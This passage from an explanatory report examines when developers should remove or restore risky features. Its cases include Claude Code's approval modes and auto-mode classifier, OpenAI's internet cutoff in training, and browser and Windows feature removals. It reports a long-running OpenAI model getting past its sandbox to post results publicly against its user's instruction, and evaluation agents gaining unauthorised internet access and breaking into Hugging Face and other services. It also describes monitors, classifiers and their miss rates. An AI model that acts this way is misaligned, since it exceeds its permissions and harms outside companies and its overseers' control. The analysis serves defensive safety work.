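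This structure limits what a confused agent can reach, but the gate still has to let legitimate messages through. In the Marketplace sale, Muse gave the seller's address to a buyer, which sellers sometimes want it to do. Software outside the model can enforce a rule about addresses only after someone has decided when the agent may share one.

Connecting many tools to one agent also makes control of that agent more valuable to an attacker. In September 2026 the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. Malware already on the computer could change an undocumented setting, redirect the app's dictation traffic and capture the token used to control the agent. Wardle showed that someone who hijacked a session could locate a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the flaw within a day by removing the setting from the released app. Ordinary users probably lost very little from the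 change.

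## Autonomy: approval settings, long unattended runs and live internet access

Dots and Muse depend on users reading the approval requests that come before many risky actions. The best evidence on whether people read them comes from coding agents, whose users answer such requests frequently.

### Five ways to supervise a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced an alternative, explains that the agent asked by default before every file write and shell command. This was safe, but a programmer couldn't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* compares the main approval settings.

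| Setting | What checks an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | The user | The user stops reading them |
| List of permitted commands | Nothing, if the command is on the list | One broad entry can permit almost anything |
| Sandbox | Software that confines the agent | Each new ability needs configuring, and network access breaks the isolation |
| Bypass mode, which runs everything without asking | Nothing | There is no protection |
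| Auto mode | A second AI model | That model makes mistakes |

Lists of permitted commands can fail in the same way as lists of permitted domains for images, because an entry may allow more than its author realises. Permission to run Python, for example, allows far more than permission to run a code formatter, because the agent can write a Python program to do nearly anything.

Broad permission rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% whose rules, such as blanket permission for Python, were "essentially equivalent in practice".

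Many users had also turned off some or all prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Prompts prevent no harm in sessions that bypass them, and a developer estimating how much harm prompts prevent has to count those sessions too.

### Do people read what they approve?

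Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. Neither figure proves that people approve without reading, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred deserved a refusal. To measure attention, a researcher has to insert a request that any careful reader would refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. The 1,053 paid professional testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

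That decline fits approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "yes" that people form after many harmless requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes couldn't harm them, so they may have been less careful than programmers protecting their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting a replacement for prompts. But even if people rejected three times as large a share of dangerous commands in their own work, they would still approve about 59% of them.

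Users respond differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task. They reject 39% of plans. Many of those rejections probably reflect technical preferences, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger, but it suggests that they read the plans. Users see a plan before the work starts and usually have an opinion about it.

### A classifier in place of the user

In auto mode, ordinary software allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project, which a programmer can review and undo. A second AI model, used as a classifier, decides whether to allow everything else. It receives the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decisions. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, so an instruction hidden in them can't reach it directly.

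In the tester study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Requiring human approval as well would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%, because people refused just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

Anthropic had to choose between interrupting users and missing dangerous actions. Anthropic's classifier has a fast first stage that flags actions and a slower second stage that reconsiders them. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

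| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduced needless blocks from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000, but more than doubled the misses. The 17% miss rate is based on nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite its history. Anthropic has not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without drawbacks that outweigh the benefit.

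Tests with attackers are encouraging but hard to interpret. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Little of this result is due to the classifier, because the newest Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of such attacks without it. The attacks had also been tuned to an older Claude model, so this test was weaker than one in which attackers adapt to the defence.

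The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence that automatic review helps. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer switched on. The reviewer therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

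Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier directly. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of Apollo's attacks, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and small-team plans from 14 August 2026. In Feng and colleagues' terms, this moved users from approver towards observer, and Anthropic's evidence suggests that it made most of them safer. Lowering an agent's autonomy is therefore not always the cautious choice, because the lower level may depend on attention that users don't give.

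Auto mode is still a mitigation. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outsider, but the classifier first has to recognise that an action would do so. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes risky changes to systems that customers rely on. It also admits that someone who carefully checks every action may lose protection by switching to auto mode.

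### Fewer questions, on a separate screen

Approval is more useful when the agent asks rarely. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant sends 40 emails a day and asks about each one. After a working week she has answered 200 requests, nearly all of them harmless. If it asks only about addresses she has never written to, she might see two requests a day, and she has to judge only the unfamiliar address in each.

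Even then, an attacker should not be able to choose when the user is asked for approval. The worked example assumed that users approve addresses carefully, so the recipient check stopped 95% of the harm. If an injected instruction can make the assistant ask the user to approve a new address in the middle of a task, and users refuse only 13.6% of such requests, the check stops only about 14% of those attacks. If all the harm came from such attacks, the yearly saving from removing unattended sending would rise from zero to about $8.1m, against a cost of $1m.

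The company can avoid this by letting users add addresses only on a settings page that the assistant can't open or link to. The bookkeeper then spends a minute adding each new customer's address, and nothing in an invoice can prompt her to do it.

Claude Code also keeps questions to the user rare by usually having the agent look for a safer route itself when the classifier blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limits how long an agent can keep trying after being refused, which matters more as agents become more persistent.

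### A long-running model, paused and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and OpenAI had given some staff limited, monitored access to it. During this internal use, it often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox, where previous models had stopped and returned to the user. Sometimes it looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

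In one case, staff asked the model to improve a public benchmark result and post the outcome only to Slack, the company's internal chat. Under the benchmark's instructions, participants submit results to GitHub, where anyone can read them. The model followed those instructions and got past its sandbox to do so. No attacker was involved, but the model put text from its working material ahead of its user's instruction, as happens in a prompt injection.

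OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak did no obvious damage, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the file had contained payroll data.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long run can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. Approval prompts are badly suited to catching this because they show the user one step at a time.

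OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, because it had found that its models got worse at this as runs went on. It built a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it until the user has reviewed it, and it made the model's actions easier for users to see. The monitor preserved more of the model's usefulness than a time limit would have, since OpenAI built the model for its ability to keep working.

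To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt succeed in bypassing the safeguards.

This evidence is enough for limited access by staff who know the risks, but it wouldn't justify a wide release. OpenAI gave no catch rate. The replay was also an easy test, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to the same kinds of incident. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop if it hadn't timed out. On a machine running other people's work, that could have caused a serious loss.

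### The Hugging Face incident

On 20 July, the date of that account, OpenAI's investigators linked agents in the company's internal security evaluations to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. They reached the internet without permission and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services.

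OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the evaluations were supposed to run isolated from the internet. The agents regained access through their own behaviour, so switching it off had not removed the feature.

OpenAI also ran these evaluations without many of the safeguards that protect its customers. It later found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it in this kind of test. But the evaluation is meant to measure what a model can do with fewer safeguards, so a developer who restores them learns less about the model, even if restoring them seems easy. Containment therefore has to provide most of the protection in such tests.

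Monitoring could have provided more of it. OpenAI was already using monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, but had not applied them to these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring of such behaviour. The incident does not show that the restored long-running model's safeguards failed, because they did not cover these runs.

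OpenAI also missed an earlier chance to act. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent gain unauthorised internet access, almost eight weeks before the company connected its agents to Hugging Face. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant the agents' behaviour was. A rule for withdrawing features can only help if the evidence reaches someone with the power to withdraw them.

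A narrower restriction might have prevented much of the trouble. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 (22%) of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages to one another. The agents that worked longest on a problem were the main source of the incident. OpenAI could have limited agents' effort or let them declare a task impossible without penalty. It would have lost some information, because unsolved tasks are the ones that reveal when a new model has become more capable. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely when a task appears broken or impossible.

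### From case-by-case restoration to a stored web

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly. It then reviewed the remaining research jobs individually, letting some resume under stronger controls and keeping others paused until engineers had changed them.

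It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Work on customer products continued, but its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

At this stage OpenAI was repairing and restricting internet access rather than abandoning it. On 20 September, a model in training reached the web again. OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). Eight days into that episode, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any such training run before continuing it.

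On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its most advanced models would now practise on a stored copy of the web. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of these models had resumed by then.

OpenAI tested the new barriers by telling its strongest models to break through them. The attempts used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models found holes. OpenAI fixed those and contributed repairs to several widely used open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. According to Kitson, OpenAI says its monitors currently catch every attempt to get through, but accepts that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses.

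This makes the removal less certain than GitHub's removal of images from Copilot Chat. GitHub could delete the code that displayed them. OpenAI has to stop software that is searching for an internet connection from finding one, and its training systems need some outside connections. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, lists connections for performance measurements, logs and identity checks. Some testing also needs outside access. The software could use any of these connections to reach the internet, and OpenAI considers complete isolation impractical for now.

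Anthropic took a similar step on a smaller scale. It recently disabled live web access in its internal evaluations, Kitson reports.

### What models can't practise on stored pages

Stored web pages can serve much of the purpose of live internet access. OpenAI saved and indexed real pages so that a model can still practise searching, reading and operating a browser. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode also relies on stored pages.

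OpenAI tells customers not to use offline web search where they need up-to-the-minute information, a guarantee that a particular page will be available, or evidence fit for an audit. These gaps probably matter less for training. A model can learn to compare two suppliers' prices from last year's prices, as long as the scoring uses them too. Stored pages also have an advantage in training, because the same pages are available on every attempt at a task and the developer can leave out those that give away the answers.

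The larger loss is practice with sites that respond. A stored page can't confirm a booking, reject a badly completed form or change while the agent is reading it. Developers can build imitation shops and booking sites, but each one takes work and behaves only as its makers expected. A model trained this way won't use the live web until after training, and it may be less prepared for sites that behave unexpectedly.

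Training offline moves some of the risk to that first use. This is a concern because OpenAI's existing tests missed problems with its long-running model that later appeared in real use. A developer who trains offline needs a period of limited, closely watched use before release, and should count the resources this takes as part of the removal.

OpenAI cut its most advanced training off from the internet within about three months of the Hugging Face incident. Not long before, people at AI companies had described doing this for AI development as almost unworkable, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *OpenAI přešla na trénink bez internetu* (Kurfürst, 2026). They may have been right about the difficulty, but they seem to have overestimated how much training depended on a live connection. Developers who ask their own staff how much a system depends on a feature should expect a similar error,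 because the staff know the existing system best and have had no reason to design an alternative.

### What pauses and monitoring cost

OpenAI has not published a total financial cost. It reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research" and says it moved staff to security, safety and alignment (making models behave as people intend). The two training suspensions lasted about four weeks in total, but some research jobs and the largest run stayed on hold for longer.

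OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A fast detector checks every token a model produces and passes anything worrying to slower AI investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models use to generate the output being monitored.

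On a fixed stock of machines, that overhead reduces the work done by about 17%, because each unit of work now takes 1.2 units of computing power. If the machines did only monitored work, the loss over a year would equal almost nine weeks of output, about twice the length of the two suspensions. The real figure is lower because much of OpenAI's computing power does other things, and the overhead varies a good deal between jobs. Continuous monitoring may well reduce output more over time than a pause does, although a pause attracts more attention.

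Monitoring is also too slow to prevent some kinds of harm. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and for the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm or pause the run. An hour would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where the agents worked for days, but too late for the bookkeeper, whose assistant can send the payroll file in a second. A monitor that can stop a run itself, like the one OpenAI built for its long-running model, partly solves this problem, and OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

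OpenAI still has to pay for monitoring after removing live web access, partly to check that the models stay offline. The cost of mitigation, m, therefore cancels out of the decision formula, and removal is worthwhile only if (1 − e − d)H is greater than V + T. Developers who expect savings on monitoring to cover the cost of a removal should check that the removal would end the need for monitoring.

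### Why one feature came back and the other didn't

OpenAI restored long unattended runs within weeks but kept live internet access in training turned off. This was in large part because only internet access had a substitute. A model can practise most of what it would do online using a stored copy of the web. Making a long-running model stop every ten minutes would remove the ability that distinguishes it from an ordinary model, so OpenAI had no substitute for unattended runs.

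The agents with internet access also harmed outside companies, which had no part in the evaluation and could not stop it. Most of the long-running model's unwanted actions affected OpenAI's own systems, and the staff using it could watch the run and stop it.

Models in training are also harder to trust because, as OpenAI points out, they may not have completed safety training. Training can make the problem worse, because a model that gets a better score by finding an answer online learns to do it again. OpenAI found increasingly frequent attempts of this general kind during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the Hugging Face incident. A monitor that alerts staff an hour later may limit the damage but still let the model learn from its success. Removing internet access prevents that success, as long as the model can't get around the block.

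The September incident was probably decisive. After July, OpenAI could reasonably believe it had a set of flaws to repair, and it spent weeks repairing them. Then another model in training got online by a different route, and the pattern seemed to resemble Log4j's message lookups, where each repair left another way to produce the same behaviour.

OpenAI made opposite decisions about the long-running model and the live web while the evidence was still incomplete. It restored the model only to a limited group and under a monitor, and it plans to keep the live web out of training only until it has stronger security. Both decisions are provisional, so they may differ less than they seem to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, makes the same division, with containment for models during research and close monitoring for models that staff use.

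## Carrying out a removal and deciding when to restore

A developer can carry out a justified removal badly. Customers may learn of it from an error message, a temporary exception may last for years, or the feature may return with the same weakness. The table sets out eight steps for a planned removal. In an emergency, the developer switches the feature off first and completes the other steps afterwards.

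| Step | What decides how to do it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure use | Who would lose something, including people who use the feature without knowing it | Complaints come from groups that the count missed |
| 2. Name a substitute | What the heaviest users need | Users build their own |
| 3. Choose emergency or scheduled removal | Whether attackers are using the flaw, and whether a mitigation can hold them off meanwhile | Attacks continue during the notice period, or customers' systems stop without warning |
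| 4. Announce | What customers must do, and whether the feature is meant to return | Customers put off moving because they expect it back |
| 5. Switch off in stages | Whether broken work or continued attacks would do more harm | Breakage appears only at full scale, or attackers turn to whoever still has the feature |
| 6. Grant exceptions that expire | Who cannot move yet, and why | The same users keep renewing |
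| 7. Watch for harm and workarounds | Where users and attackers would go next | Recorded harm falls while users report new kinds |
| 8. Review on a set date | What has changed since the removal | The date passes without a decision |

### SharedArrayBuffer: gone within days

SharedArrayBuffer is a JavaScript object that lets parallel threads of a web page share memory instead of sending one another copies of data. Chrome added it in July 2017, according to Google's *SharedArrayBuffer updates in Android Chrome 88 and Desktop Chrome 92*. Six months later, researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in common processors that lets a program infer the contents of memory it isn't allowed to read.

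Spectre attacks depend on measuring very short times, so browser makers made the clocks available to web pages less precise. But a page could use shared memory to build its own clock, with one thread adding to a number as fast as possible while another read it. Google found no way to prevent this without seriously disrupting legitimate code, so it disabled shared memory altogether.

| Browser | Switched off | Returned | Condition for its return |
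|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 3 January 2018 | January 2020 | Microsoft had rebuilt Edge on Chrome's code |
| Firefox | 4 January 2018 | July 2020 | Isolated pages only |
| Chrome on desktop | 5 January 2018 | July 2018 | A separate process for each site; isolated pages only from July 2021 |
| Chrome on Android | 5 January 2018 | January 2021 | Isolated pages only |
| Safari | January 2018 | December 2021 | Isolated pages only |

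None of the companies set a date for restoring SharedArrayBuffer. Hazen (2018) came closest to setting a condition, writing in *Mitigating speculative execution side-channel attacks in Microsoft Edge and Internet Explorer* that Microsoft would reconsider once it was confident that attackers could not use the feature. Mozilla's *Mitigations landing for new class of timing attack* (2018) described disabling it in Firefox as a partial, short-term measure.

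Browser makers could not fix Spectre, which is a flaw in the processor, so they limited what an attacker could read. Mozilla's *Safely reviving shared memory* (2020) explains that the attack works only if attacker and victim share a process, the isolated area of memory in which a program runs. By July 2018, Chrome on desktop gave each site its own process, but a page could still load pictures and scripts from other sites into that process, along with any private data in them. Chrome filtered out content in the wrong format, such as a bank balance requested as an image, but a private photo at an address the attacker could guess would still have got through.

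The browser makers then agreed on stricter conditions for shared memory. A page can use it if the page is sent with two headers. One blocks content from other sites unless those sites consent, and the other cuts the page's links to other sites' windows. WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, adopted the same headers.

Developers lost speed at first, and some later lost access to advertising and outside services. Mears explains in *How we're bringing Google Earth to the web* that Google Earth unpacks map data on a background thread, and that it had to run more slowly on one thread in browsers without shared memory. The makers of Godot, a free game engine, built version 4 around shared memory and then found that many users struggled to set up isolated pages. In *Progress report web export in 4.3*, they admit that they "bet on the wrong horse" and complain that isolation cut games off from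 advertising and outside services.

### ms-appinstaller: removed, restored, removed again

Microsoft's ms-appinstaller handler let users install a Windows program from a website link without first downloading the whole package. The Record's *Microsoft temporarily disables MSIX protocol handler following malware abuse* reports that the criminals behind the Emotet malware found a way to fake the signatures on such packages. Microsoft issued a patch in December 2021, but attacks continued, and it disabled the handler in February 2022. BornCity's *Microsoft disables MSIX ms-appinstaller protocol handler in Windows (Feb. 2022)* suggests that many administrators had never installed the patch.

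In *Disabling the MSIX ms-appinstaller protocol handler*, Hartono (2022) promised that Microsoft would test thoroughly before restoring the handler. Microsoft put a fix into test versions of Windows that summer and later restored the handler for everyone. Microsoft's *Financially motivated threat actors misusing App Installer* (2023) reports that at least four criminal groups had been using it to spread malware since mid-November 2023, in some cases as a first step towards ransomware. On 28 December, Microsoft (2023) announced that it had disabled the handler again.

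In 2023, attackers built imitation download pages for programs such as Zoom and offered malicious packages with working signatures, so they apparently didn't need to fake one. The installer even showed an unfamiliar publisher's name. Microsoft thinks they chose the handler because it could bypass SmartScreen, its reputation check, and the browser's warnings about downloaded programs. Microsoft had repaired one flaw and restored a feature that still let attackers avoid those checks. The browser makers, by contrast, had restored shared memory only after limiting what a successful attack could reach.

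In October 2024, Microsoft added a warning and a SmartScreen check to the handler. Microsoft's *App Installer Security Features* shows that a user can click past a failed check, so the check is only a mitigation. Microsoft's *Distribution feature status*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists the handler as off by default for consumers, but administrators can turn it on for their organisations.

### Measuring, announcing and switching off

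Chrome's engineers had little data on usage when they disabled SharedArrayBuffer. BradN (2018) wrote in *Disabling SharedArrayBuffer* only that they believed usage was "relatively low". They had better data by November 2020, when Vahl (2020) proposed in *Intent to Ship* to limit shared memory on desktop computers to isolated pages. Chrome then had a separate counter for the use that the new rule would block. It stood at 1.6%, which one reviewer called rather high.

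Site owners often didn't know they were among that 1.6%. In March 2021, Google emailed the owners of affected sites, and some found the message hard to understand. Google's longer explanation, *關於 SharedArrayBuffer 物件郵件的說明* (2021), noted that the code might have come from a framework, a library or another outside supplier. People who use agents may also not know which features they rely on. If a contractor set up the bookkeeper's assistant to send payment reminders every Friday, she might not understand a notice about "unattended sending", so the developer should tell her which task will stop.

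Rick Byers, another reviewer of Vahl's plan, said that in Chrome's experience automatic warnings do little to reduce use, and that developers stop noticing them. He suggested contacting the largest users directly before showing warnings to everyone. An AI developer can do this only if it records how much each customer uses the feature.

In an emergency, a developer has no time to give notice, but it can still publish a full explanation when it switches the feature off. Microsoft didn't do this when it disabled the ms-appinstaller protocol in 2022. In the forum thread *The ms-appinstaller protocol has been disabled*, bvenhaus said he had learned of the removal because visitors to his site saw an error message. Another developer asked whether the handler would ever return, because he didn't want to build an alternative and then see the handler restored. A third complained after more than a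 month that Microsoft had given no news of progress. Even a developer with no return date can promise an update on a particular day and say whether customers should rebuild now or wait.

Microsoft had a good substitute. Website owners could delete the first part of the link, so that visitors downloaded the file and then opened it. This added a step for visitors and gave their antivirus software a chance to check the file. But it didn't help everyone. One company had shipped a program containing the old link on thousands of other firms' drives and had no way to change it.

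If attackers are not yet active, the developer can remove the feature in stages. A 2026 plan from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, does this for fenced frames, a way of embedding one page in another. The engineers first replace some of the feature's commands with stubs, which accept calls but do nothing, so that pages using them don't crash. Next they remove the feature in test versions, and then for 1% of ordinary users. If nothing breaks, they need a separate approval to remove it for everyone.

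An AI developer can copy these stages but should change the stub. If an agent calls a withdrawn email tool and gets no error, it may tell the bookkeeper that it sent her message. The stub should report that the tool is unavailable and that the agent must ask her what to do, because a persistent agent might otherwise look for another way to send the message.

The order of the stages should depend on the main danger. If the developer is mostly worried about breaking customers' work, it should start with a random 1% of accounts, which also provides a comparison group for measuring displacement. If attackers are already stealing payroll files, it should start with every account that handles payrolls.

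### An exception that passed its deadline

Vahl's plan let sites that were not ready apply for a temporary exception, due to end two Chrome versions, or about three months, later. After feedback from developers, Google (2021) delayed the restriction itself by one version, to Chrome 92. It then repeatedly extended the exception. In May 2025, Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* (2025) asked for "the final extension". In October the team asked for another, to Chrome 146, because Google Earth had not finished moving. In April 2026, a developer noticed that the listed end was now Chrome 149, and wrote that a fifth of his company's clients still hadn't made the change.

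The exception lasted mainly because the remaining sites had no workable substitute. They relied on content from other companies, each of which also had to adopt the new headers. Google also acknowledged that isolation broke sign-in and payment windows, and said it didn't plan to end the exception until easier forms of isolation were available. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* describes an easier form designed partly for these sites, which reached desktop Chrome only in version 137, nearly four years after the restriction began.

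The extensions were arguably reasonable, since desktop Chrome already gave each site its own process, and use of the object without isolation had fallen to about 0.0209% of page loads by the time Chromium made an earlier request. Some of this fall was due to the rule itself, because sites without an exception could no longer use the object and so were no longer counted.

Leaving the exception open to newcomers is harder to defend, because new customers can start depending on a feature that the developer is trying to remove, and an attacker might apply for the exception too. In October 2025, a reviewer asked whether the team had closed it to new sites, as they had discussed a year earlier, and an engineer replied in Chromium's public discussion that "unfortunately" they had not.

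Google ran another exception more strictly. When it changed how Chrome stores data for embedded sites, each site that wanted more time had to apply for renewal or lose its exception. Google's *Storage Partitioning deprecation trial renewal* explains that staff review each request, approve or deny it with reasons, and require the site to install a new token.

For an agent feature, the developer could also make each renewal narrower. The bookkeeper's employer might keep unattended sending for 90 days, then for another 90 days only for messages to existing customers. The developer and the employer would learn which messages need to be sent unattended, and an attacker could do less with the narrower feature.

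### Old versions and less safe tools

Removing a feature from software on users' machines protects only those who receive the update. In 2023, Microsoft's customers had to check their version of App Installer because several older versions still had the handler enabled. *Defense Techniques* (text/plain, 2023) describes how administrators could also block the handler's links in the browser. Removal is easier for an AI developer when the agent runs on the developer's own servers. If part of the agent runs on the user's computer, the developer can block requests from outdated versions at the server, though this will cut off customers who can't update quickly.

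Users may also replace the feature with something worse. After Microsoft disabled the handler in 2022, one developer had his program download each update as a zip file and install it with a script. This worked only on computers in developer mode, a setting that relaxes Windows' restrictions on what people can install. Other developers warned that their customers were no longer getting security updates. The South African tax service created a similar workaround on a larger scale when it released its own Flash browser.

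One likely destination for users who lose an agent feature is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to any accounts they choose. Someone whose commercial assistant can no longer send messages unattended could set up OpenClaw to do it, without the commercial developer's monitoring or recipient check. There is no good public evidence of how many people have moved to self-hosted agents because a commercial developer removed a feature. Many of OpenClaw's users may just want an agent they control or a lower bill.

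Removing a feature could fail to reduce total harm even if only a small share of its users switch to a riskier tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people use a feature that causes an average of $10 of harm per user each year. Removing it prevents $1m of harm a year. If 5% of them switch to a self-hosted agent that causes $200 of harm per user each year, they suffer $1m of harm, which cancels the benefit. The break-even share is the harm per user before removal divided by the harm per user in the new tool, which here is 10/200, or 5%.

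The displacement term in the decision formula covers only attackers who change their methods, so the developer has to count harm to users who leave separately. That harm will not appear in the developer's own logs, but the developer can ask departing customers what they will use instead and compare the answers of those who lost the feature with those of a group that kept it. If many name a riskier tool, a narrower version of the feature may protect users better than removing it. The developer still doesn't have to offer everything that someone can build at home, because most people would rather accept a decent substitute than maintain their own software.

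### Who should decide

The team that owns a feature knows its value best but also has the strongest reason to keep it, and its members may honestly believe that the next patch will work. Security staff have the opposite bias, since people will blame them for a leak but rarely for removing a useful feature too early.

It seems best for the product team to estimate the feature's value, the security team to estimate the harm, and someone who isn't responsible for the feature's revenue to decide. In an emergency, security staff should be able to switch the feature off without asking for approval. A full decision would then be due within a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours. The product team could appeal but could not restore the feature on its own. Whoever decides should record the reasons and a review date, so that extending an exception past that date requires a signature.

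Chromium's process has some of this separation. Engineers need reviewers' approval before removing a feature or extending an exception, and one reviewer who approved Vahl's plan worked for Igalia, another software company. Google still had a conflict of interest when it extended an exception that its own product needed. The discussion was public, so outsiders could see that Google Earth was the reason for the extension and that the team had not closed registrations, but the team still missed its deadlines.

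Outsiders can check whether a feature has been removed from an AI product without seeing the company's code. To test whether an assistant still loads outside images, a researcher can add a harmless instruction to a document in her own account, telling the assistant to load an image from her server, and see whether the server receives a request. If it does, the removal has failed. A test that produces no request covers only one route in one version, so she should repeat it in the phone app and after updates.

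Someone outside the company can't find out how many customers still have an exception that lets them use a removed feature, how much harm the company has recorded, or what the feature earns. The company could publish the number of exceptions and their end dates without revealing anything useful to attackers. Auditors could examine the incident records and revenue figures in confidence.

### A test for restoring an agent feature

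A developer should restore a removed feature only when it can meet four conditions. The table applies them to the two cases.

| Condition | Shared memory in Firefox, 2020 | ms-appinstaller after the 2022 removal |
|---|---|---|
| The cause has changed | Yes; only isolated pages could use it | In part; Microsoft fixed the spoofing, but the handler still bypassed download checks |
| Independent attackers have tested it | Browser makers worked out the design in public; Mozilla's announcement names no outside attack test | Microsoft promised thorough testing but did not say that outsiders would do it |
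| A limited release has gone well | Only sites that adopted the new headers got it | Test versions of Windows came first |
| An off-switch is ready | Yes, built before the return | Administrators had a policy setting; Microsoft later sent an update |

"Cause" here means whatever allowed the flaw to do harm. A developer who can't repair the flaw can meet the condition with a firm rule that limits the damage, such as page isolation for Spectre or a recipient check for the bookkeeper's assistant. A newer model that merely resists more attacks would not meet the condition.

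The testers should not work for the developer, and they should be given a goal rather than a list of old attacks. A tester who repeated the 2021 signature trick against the restored ms-appinstaller might have found that the repair worked. A tester told to get malware onto a computer through a link, by any means, would have had a better chance of finding the method that criminals used in 2023. For the assistant, the goal would be to get any payroll data to an outside address. The developer should pay the testers for each success.

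A limited release has to be large enough to reveal a rare problem. If one user in 10,000 suffers a leak each month, the developer needs about 30,000 user-months to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, since 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 is about 0.95. That could be 10,000 users for three months. OpenAI's release of its long-running model to a limited group of staff helped find frequent misbehaviour, but a small group will usually miss rarer failures.

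A trial without attacks may also mean that attackers ignored the feature because it had so few users to target. Microsoft lists Windows updates from as early as October 2022 that contained vulnerable versions of App Installer, about a year before the new wave of attacks. The developer should therefore schedule another review for several months after full release and keep paying testers until then.

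The off-switch should work without waiting for users to update, and ideally without breaking everything that depends on the feature. Mozilla built one before it restored shared memory. If someone finds a new attack, Mozilla can stop threads that share memory from running at the same time. Attackers then can't use those threads to build the precise clock, and websites keep working, though more slowly. Similarly, a developer could switch an email assistant from sending messages to drafting them.

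Staff should practise using the switch, because the instructions for it can be wrong. In 2023, Microsoft told administrators who still needed the ms-appinstaller handler to set its policy to "Disabled", but Microsoft's later status page has the opposite instruction, to choose "Enabled".

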